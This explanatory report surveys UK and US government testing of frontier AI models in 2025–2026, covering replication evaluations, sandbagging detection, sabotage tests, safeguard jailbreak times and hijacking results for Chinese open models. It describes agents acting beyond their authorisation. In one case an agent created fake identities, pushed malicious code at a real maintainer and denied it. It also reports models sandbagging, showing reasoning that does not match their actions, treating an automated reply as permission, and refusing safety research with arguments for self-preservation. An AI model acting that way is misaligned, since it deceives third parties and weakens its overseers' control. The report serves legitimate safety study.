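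Several of these measures are defences that the ranges lacked, especially monitoring and rapid response. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, but wrote that it had become urgent.

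## What have government testers concluded about models acting outside human control?

Governments worry that a model might act without instructions, for example by copying itself to other computers or deceiving the people in charge of it. To do either, a model would need both the ability and some tendency to use it. Most of the public government evidence on ability and tendency comes from UK AISI. In December 2025 the institute judged that a model trying to copy itself across the internet would be unlikely to succeed, and it had no evidence that any model had tried without instructions. Seven months later, agents in one of its own cyber tests acted against real people without authorisation. The institute concluded that such behaviour is possible, but it can't yet say how likely it is outside a test.

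### Could a model copy itself to other computers?

If a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, switching off the original would no longer stop it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations it introduced in spring 2025, to test the skills a model would need to copy itself in this way. AISI's Trends Report gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

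The 11 tasks cover four stages: getting the model's weights, getting computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. They are simplified versions of real steps, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. A real attempt would require the model to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing. The best models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

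An average score therefore overstates how close a model is to copying itself. Suppose that a model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time (the numbers are invented). Its average is 60%, but its chance of getting through all four in a single attempt is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 6.5%,

and that ignores the chance that someone notices and stops it.

The institute concluded that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". It based that judgement on models from summer 2025, and related skills have improved since. In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network, and a model that can break into computers doesn't have to pay for them. But those models were following instructions to attack, and the test did not require them to copy themselves. The result is a reason to repeat the replication tests, but it can't replace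 them.

It would also help a model outside human control to work out who is watching it. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. The agent did not escape, but an agent that knows who is testing it could more easily behave differently during the test.

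### Could a model hide what it can do?

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that models can sandbag when told to. They can do badly on dangerous tasks while keeping their normal scores on harmless ones, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. Even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could sandbag.

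The institute has tried two ways of catching models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One uses a monitor that reads the model's answers and written reasoning. The other uses a "deception probe", a program trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. With small models, the probe worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitor became less accurate as the tasks got harder. With a larger model on a complex task, both became less accurate. This may be because models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and these are difficult to tell from deliberate ones. If so, detection is weakest on the hard tasks that testers use to look for dangerous abilities.

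The institute also found sandbagging harder to detect when researchers trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they told it to underperform. A model that learned to sandbag during training might therefore be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

### The alignment tests of November 2025

UK AISI tests what models tend to do through alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model reliably follows the goals its developers intended. In November 2025 it reported on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full methods and results and also covers OpenAI's GPT-5. The testers examined whether a model would sabotage safety research, because a model that secretly did this work badly could make later models more dangerous.

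In the test, the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model, Sonnet 4.5, plays the user and makes up the software tools' responses. The assistant has to improve, change or monitor an AI model, which in some versions is the assistant itself. Some tasks would make that model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities. Each task gives the assistant chances to do poor work on purpose. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the assistant was working on its own replacement, and whether a user was present.

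Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. The automated marker flagged a few cases, but staff reviewed a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. They sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, or that people should oversee any training of the model itself. How often they refused depended largely on the purpose of the research, while the threat of replacement made no overall difference. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from the institute's staff to format text describing these test scenarios. An open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, because the researchers know about it and can do the work another way. Still, a model that decides which safety research it will help with places a small limit on human control.

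The models may also have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 13% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17% with it, compared with 27% and 36% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the testers could not read that model's reasoning.

The institute had tried to make the simulation convincing by imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This worked for ordinary programming. Shown a real session and a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could recognise the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. More realistic software can't fully solve this problem, because models can recognise the test from the task itself.

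Finding no sabotage also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model sabotaged 1% of such tasks, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 100 runs would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The testers had no confirmed example of sabotage to help them adjust the automated marker, so they could not be sure how much sabotage it would miss. Souly and colleagues described their results as only "some evidence against" a tendency to sabotage. They added that a model might wait to commit sabotage until it was confident nobody would catch it.

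A month later, the institute said in its Trends Report that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to sandbag or replicate themselves. This accurately summarized its tests, but those tests could easily have missed a rare or well-hidden tendency.

### The sabotage tests of April 2026

In April 2026, UK AISI published an update that tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview. The study now used two tests, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, a web summary of the study. In the unprompted test, the model has an opportunity to sabotage the research. In the continuation test, it takes over a partly completed task, including steps it did not write, and the testers record whether it carries on with sabotage.

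Mythos Preview sabotaged the research in 7% of the continuation cases, and the other models did so in 0% to 4%. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its written reasoning did not match its actions. Clauday calls this a "textbook signature of covert behavior". The mismatch is a problem for any monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning, but it doesn't by itself show an intention to deceive, because that reasoning may be an incomplete account of how the model reached its decision.

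The 7% measures how often Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way, not how often it starts sabotage itself. A model in the continuation test may partly be following the pattern of the earlier steps. To help interpret the results, the institute also measured whether models recognised that they had not written those steps. It cautioned that models' awareness that they were being tested might have affected the results, in which case the true rate could be higher than measured.

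### What happened between 25 and 28 July 2026

On 21 July, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. A week later it discovered a more serious problem, which it describes in its *Incident Report* (2026). Seven models had attempted challenges on two cyber ranges, and in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorised. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, they had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

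In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, and messaged real people directly. The agent had wrongly concluded that the project would give it a way into the simulated network, and it kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. The maintainer rejected the code.

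The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the agents' actions had a limited effect outside the test. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. The incident was not an escape, because the testers had provided the internet connection.

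The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run, so the other nine runs with unauthorised actions were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

By this count, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News notes that the institute did not establish that it tested both under the same conditions. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 17 actions.

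It is also unclear what the agents believed was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the Mythos 5 agent judged it more likely that the website it was using was "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. UK AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, and it planned an independent review by METR.

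### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

The institute then built a simulation to study this behaviour safely. The agents had no access to the real internet and attacked only simulated targets. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how the testers gave GPT-6 Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at a cyber task and let it continue. They looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target uses. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again turned off.

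In results released on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The differences may partly reflect the models' skill as well as their tendency to attack, since a less capable model could attempt as many attacks and complete fewer.

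When the testers changed the instructions to permit attacks only on named local systems, Astra still "occasionally" completed an attack on another target. That wording suggests that clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is useful if a person is there to answer, and a clear refusal might have stopped some of the attacks. But it offers little protection when agents work alone, as companies increasingly let them do.

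The institute said the main limitation was that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of them. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, the institute concluded that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, but it did not estimate how often this might happen.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* seems to contradict this, since the company found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true because OpenAI's covers a range of situations, while UK AISI recreated one kind of situation in which a model had already failed.

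### Why did Mythos 5 carry on?

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the July incident. If Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. To test this, UK AISI gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether an attack would be harmful. In some versions, the testers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation.

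The warnings did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would be harmful but carried it out anyway. In other cases, it argued wrongly that the target was simulated. It never argued wrongly that a target was real. The institute called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the errors consistently favoured continuing the task. Mythos 5 showed it more often than Anthropic's less capable models did.

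Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). The 83% applies only once an agent has reached that point, and nothing similar happened in most of the July runs. The replays are most useful for comparing the models, because all of them faced similar conditions, which they did not in July.

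These experiments make it less likely that the attack was an honest mistake, but they don't rule it out. The replays were experiments, so a model that suspected this had some reason to doubt the warning about a real person. The institute acknowledges that knowing they were in a simulation may have changed the models' behaviour. It also says that a model's written reasoning alone can't establish what caused its actions, and that it studied only cyber evaluations. But it found similar behaviour in other models, including GPT-6 Astra, so a peculiarity of Mythos 5 probably doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

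False justifications also make a model harder to supervise. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. It also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Both statements can be true if other monitors would have caught it.

### Present danger or faulty test?

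Some commentators treat these results as a sign of present danger. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places the July incident in a "growing string of disclosures" that includes incidents at both developers. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, goes further and suggests that the evidence about Astra may be among "our last warnings". UK AISI's account partly supports this reading. The institute wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It added that several attempts failed only narrowly, because a person was paying attention rather than because a technical barrier stopped them.

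Others mainly blame the test. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* argues that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own" but that testers can easily set them up to attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both said the test conditions did not represent normal use, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*.

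The testers made mistakes. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. The testers also had no purpose-built monitoring in place during the runs.

These faults explain how the agents could reach real people, and the faulty prompt may explain why some looked for a way around the task. They don't explain why an agent chose to deceive people, which nobody had instructed it to do. Some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The later experiments also suggest that the set-up was not the whole problem, since Astra sometimes attacked despite a clear scope and Mythos 5 attacked despite warnings.

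Before July, most of the public evidence on whether models tend to act outside human control came from simulations, and UK AISI had found little to report. The July incident showed that an agent could deceive real people in pursuit of an ordinary test goal. This was consistent with the institute's December 2025 statement, because no agent tried to copy itself or was found to be sandbagging. But the British government had made the broader claim that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", and the incident made that claim out of date.

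The figure of 10 runs in 122 doesn't estimate how often a model misbehaves in public use, because most users don't ask a model to break into a network and the public versions have classifiers that would block much of this conduct. The classifiers don't necessarily change what a model attempts, though, so switching them off makes a test more informative about the model's own tendencies, even if it reveals less about harm to the public.

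The results are more relevant to places where people use powerful models with fewer restrictions, such as the developers' own research departments. UK AISI likewise warns that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal or privileged settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. It acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled the incident and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, but it thinks the behaviour warrants attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new".

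The institute has since tightened its controls. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. Anthropic says that its model has improved too. In the company's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But UK AISI could not check the improvement before the release because Anthropic had not given it the new model.

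## How well do the developers' safeguards hold, according to government testers?

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every AI system it had tested. The best-defended models took hours of expert work to defeat, while others took minutes. Its testers had beaten the safeguards in 2024 too, but doing so now takes more effort for some models and some kinds of request.

### Why the case for release depends on safeguards

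A company that finds a dangerous capability in a new model can withhold the model, limit who may use it, or release it with safeguards. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in 2026 after deciding that their safeguards were "sufficient for these models to be generally available". In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it made the same case for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber security.

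Once a developer accepts that a model is capable of helping an attacker, the risk verdict depends largely on how many attackers the safeguards stop. In the invented example of Model A, the safeguards stopped 99 out of 100 would-be attackers. If they stopped only half of the 200, and the other numbers stayed the same, the extra attacks each year would come to

200 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1,

or one extra attack in ten years instead of one in 500.

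Safeguards restrict access to a model's capabilities but leave most of them in place. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that block harmful answers, and ban suspicious accounts. They may also reserve some abilities for customers whose identity they have checked. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that attackers could use a software flaw. With the looser settings for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Someone who defeats the standard safeguards could therefore gain a great deal of capability.

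### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known government result on safeguards comes from the AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, which compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, an increase the institute rounds to 40 times. Both tests covered only requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories.

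The attacks worked about equally well on both systems, with success rates of 98% on the first and 89% on the second. The institute also found that the answers it obtained with universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards.

The seven-hour attack was new, but the 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so its time leaves out the work of finding that weakness. The comparison still matters to an attacker, because an expert could not use public knowledge to defeat the system that took seven hours to break as easily as the other one.

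The UK government described the change as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But the AI Security Institute doesn't say whether the same company made both systems. If different companies did, part of the gap may reflect how much each company spent on safeguards, not what the industry learned in six months. The institute's other comparisons show that such differences can be large.

| What differs between the two tests | Shorter expert time | Longer expert time | Ratio |
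|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Company (two recent models, biological misuse) | 30 minutes | Over 5 hours | Over 10 |
| Kind of request (same model) | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) | 15 |

The institute attributes the gap between companies mainly to how much effort each puts into building and testing its defences, and to which systems get the strongest defences. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. More capable models are not necessarily better defended. In a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

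Safeguards hold better against some kinds of request than others, for both technical and commercial reasons. Some monitoring programs check for only one category of misuse. A company can also block requests more freely in a category with few legitimate uses, because it turns away fewer honest customers. This is harder in cyber security, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

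OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also suggest that protection varies between categories. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of a difficult set of biological cases but 80.6% of the cyber cases, although the two sets may not be equally hard. Protection can vary even within a category. UK AISI found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

### What does "expert effort" measure?

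The times in the Trends Report are for skilled testers, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

UK AISI's testers may also have advantages that a criminal lacks. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some of its enforcement during the tests. A criminal would not have this help and might lose their account. But a criminal can spend months on the problem, share the work with others or use a jailbreak that someone else has found.

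A rise from minutes to hours therefore deters some people much more than others. If a novice takes 20 times as long as an expert (an invented figure), the first system would take the novice a little over three hours and the second would take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Most people who were just curious or angry would give up, and the company would have weeks to notice suspicious requests from those who continued.

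A criminal group or a hostile state could hire such an expert, and seven hours is a small addition to an operation that takes months. These attackers may gain less from the model because they already have skilled people, but the extra hours do little to stop them from using it.

The expert-effort figures also don't measure how quickly a developer repairs weaknesses, which can matter as much as how long the first attack took. If the first person to find a universal jailbreak publishes it, the next attacker may need only minutes to use it, until the developer notices and repairs the weakness.

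OpenAI says in its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist. It aims to make finding one take an attacker "considerable time and effort". UK AISI's measure is a reasonable test of that aim, but neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has said how many hours would be enough.

### OpenAI's models in 2026

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that UK AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

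The system card for GPT-5.6 describes rounds of testing in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find more like them. The testers again had information that real attackers would lack.

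Most seriously, some of these jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI argues that a harmful cyber operation takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so the effort would grow quickly if an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each one. An attacker whose jailbreak works throughout the task avoids that extra effort.

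The 2026 results may still be an improvement. In the Trends Report, a universal jailbreak for non-biological requests took 10 minutes on one model, while the later cyber jailbreaks took hours. But the models were different, the earlier requests may not have been about hacking, and the testers' access may have differed.

OpenAI's own tests produced more favourable results. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks, and on none after the company strengthened the safeguards. This shows that OpenAI can fix a weakness it knows about, but UK AISI's success in every round suggests that the fixes did not prevent new attacks.

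OpenAI reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met its criteria, which require an attack to get past the company's policies while preserving the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. The private testers' result is encouraging, but the system card's account of jailbreak testing includes no result from UK AISI. Before GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI had addressed everything its private testers found, but UK AISI still expected more jailbreaks.

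The GPT-5.6 findings are also relevant to two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because OpenAI gave them the same safeguards. The new models themselves are better at refusing. In a test without the other safeguards, GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI chose attacks designed to beat its earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement.

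Developers also need safeguards against a model's own unauthorised actions, such as those in UK AISI's July cyber tests. According to OpenAI, the institute found that monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol worked well when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, but was much less reliable when it could see only the model's actions. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. The company now runs a monitor that reviews both Astra's reasoning and its actions, and can often stop a conversation. But the monitor runs alongside the agent, so Astra can take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes.

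### What remains when anyone can download the model?

Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Users of an open-weight model can remove them, and the developer can't ban those users or fix a weakness in copies people already have.

UK AISI needed 20 minutes to jailbreak an open-weight model, and some closed models took no longer. But the developer of a closed model can still improve its safeguards. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards and share the altered version, and nobody who downloads it needs a jailbreak.

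In December 2025 the AI Security Institute saw encouraging early evidence for filtering dangerous material out of training data, but it was unsure how precise and effective the method would be. Its October 2026 study of protein models left the method's durability in doubt.

The institute also believes that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used closed models can delay the point at which misuse becomes cheap and easy. It calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can put the same capabilities to good use, governments can strengthen their rules, and society can prepare for attacks. But it considers it very difficult to ensure that every system with a dangerous capability is well defended, because the cost of building such a system falls quickly.

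The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts. Using outside data, the institute estimated in 2025 that open models matched closed ones after about four months on a set of general tests, and after up to eight months on METR's tests of longer tasks. The difference may be because developers of open models concentrate on the best-known tests. The longer tasks are probably the better guide to misuse, since real attacks take many steps.

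In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders may get more time to prepare if a developer warns them before releasing a closed model. But an attacker who can jailbreak the closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one, so the delay mainly hinders people who lack the skill or patience to jailbreak.

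## What has the US institute concluded since 2025, and why did it stop publishing?

Since 2025 the US institute has mainly published assessments of Chinese open-weight models. It concluded that they trail the best American models by several months, and that the safeguards of the two newest don't stop them from helping to build cyber attacks. It has also tested many American models, but hasn't published a detailed assessment of one since the joint reports of 2024. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the institute to stop publishing model assessments. It published two more in July, and by November the Associated Press was reporting that it had stopped.

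### From "safety" to "demonstrable risks"

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. He complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main job looked much the same. It would still test models, sign voluntary agreements with developers and write guidance.

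The institute's priorities changed with its renaming, when it began to focus on "demonstrable risks" and took on the task of looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks do not include loss of control, which UK AISI tests for. The administration's AI Action Plan then directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

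The centre's current name, CAISSI, includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's page about the centre now uses "SI" instead of "AI" but keeps the 2025 wording on demonstrable risks and foreign influence.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, was the centre's first assessment of this kind. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

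In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but the centre called it only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber security and mathematics. The cyber scores were more mixed, as Kimi K2 Thinking matched V3.1's 40% on Cybench, the hacking test from the 2024 reports, but scored 50.5% on a second cyber test, compared with V3.1's 36.7%. GPT-5 was well ahead on both, with 73.5% and 65.6%.

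By May 2026 the centre was expressing the gap in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. The method comes from the marking of exams, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

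p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual successes and failures, giving each subject equal weight. It then converts the abilities to a points scale, on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The odds therefore differ by a factor of

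10^(460/400) ≈ 14,

so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. V4 Pro's level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

A single figure for ability hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, just behind GPT-5.5's 100%, but 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The 32% is partly an estimate because the centre calculated it from a sample of the challenges.

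DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The results differ mainly because the tests differ. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so V4 Pro is unlikely to have been trained on their answers. This makes CAISI's eight-month figure more credible than DeepSeek's.

The centre also reported that the Chinese model, V4 Pro, cost less to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests. In September 2025 it had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best.

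In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI both published estimates for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's are in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI's are in the study that also covered V4 Pro and put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber security.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
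| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes used different cyber tasks and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure fairly reliable for short tasks. The British range of four to seven months understates V4 Pro's lag, because on the simulated company network V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

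These lags cover only closed models that open ones have already matched, so they don't show how long open models will take to match today's best. GLM-5.2 came out after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both jumped ahead of UK AISI's earlier trends. On ExploitBench, the test of writing attacks for known flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks and Mythos Preview 57.2%. UK AISI cautions that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will make the same jump.

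Later in July the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 flaws. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Because of that one success, UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once it had access and instructions. UK AISI had reached the same judgement about Mythos Preview about three months earlier, in April, after better results on the same network. Kimi K3 was weaker, but anyone would soon be able to download it. One success shows that an attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how reliably the model could repeat it.

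The scores are also less precise than they look. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the centre's own report, and doesn't explain the difference.

### Security flaws and safeguards

The centre tests how well models resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user.

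DeepSeek's models did badly on both in 2025. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

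Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion in NIST's announcement, saying the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results are a good reason not to give a DeepSeek agent access to one's email, but the centre had tested only one company's models.

The institute's GLM-5.2 results show how much Chinese models can differ. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that testers tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When automated software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

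GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, probably because those tasks were worded without a harmful purpose. A test that used only openly malicious requests would have made GLM-5.2 look much safer than it is. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent exploit building either.

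GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results are evidence of weaker safeguards but not of effective help with a weapon.

The safeguard comparison was uneven. The centre ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers from the downloaded weights, but tested the American models with the same extra filters as their public versions. It warns that testing through Z.ai's own service might give different results. The results may therefore understate the safeguards that ordinary Z.ai customers encounter, though this hardly matters for criminals, since anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

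### Political content

The centre also tested models' political answers because of its mandate on foreign influence. In the September 2025 assessment, answers from DeepSeek's models contained four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as answers from the American models. In December the centre found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The December test used more questions, so the results of the two tests are not directly comparable.

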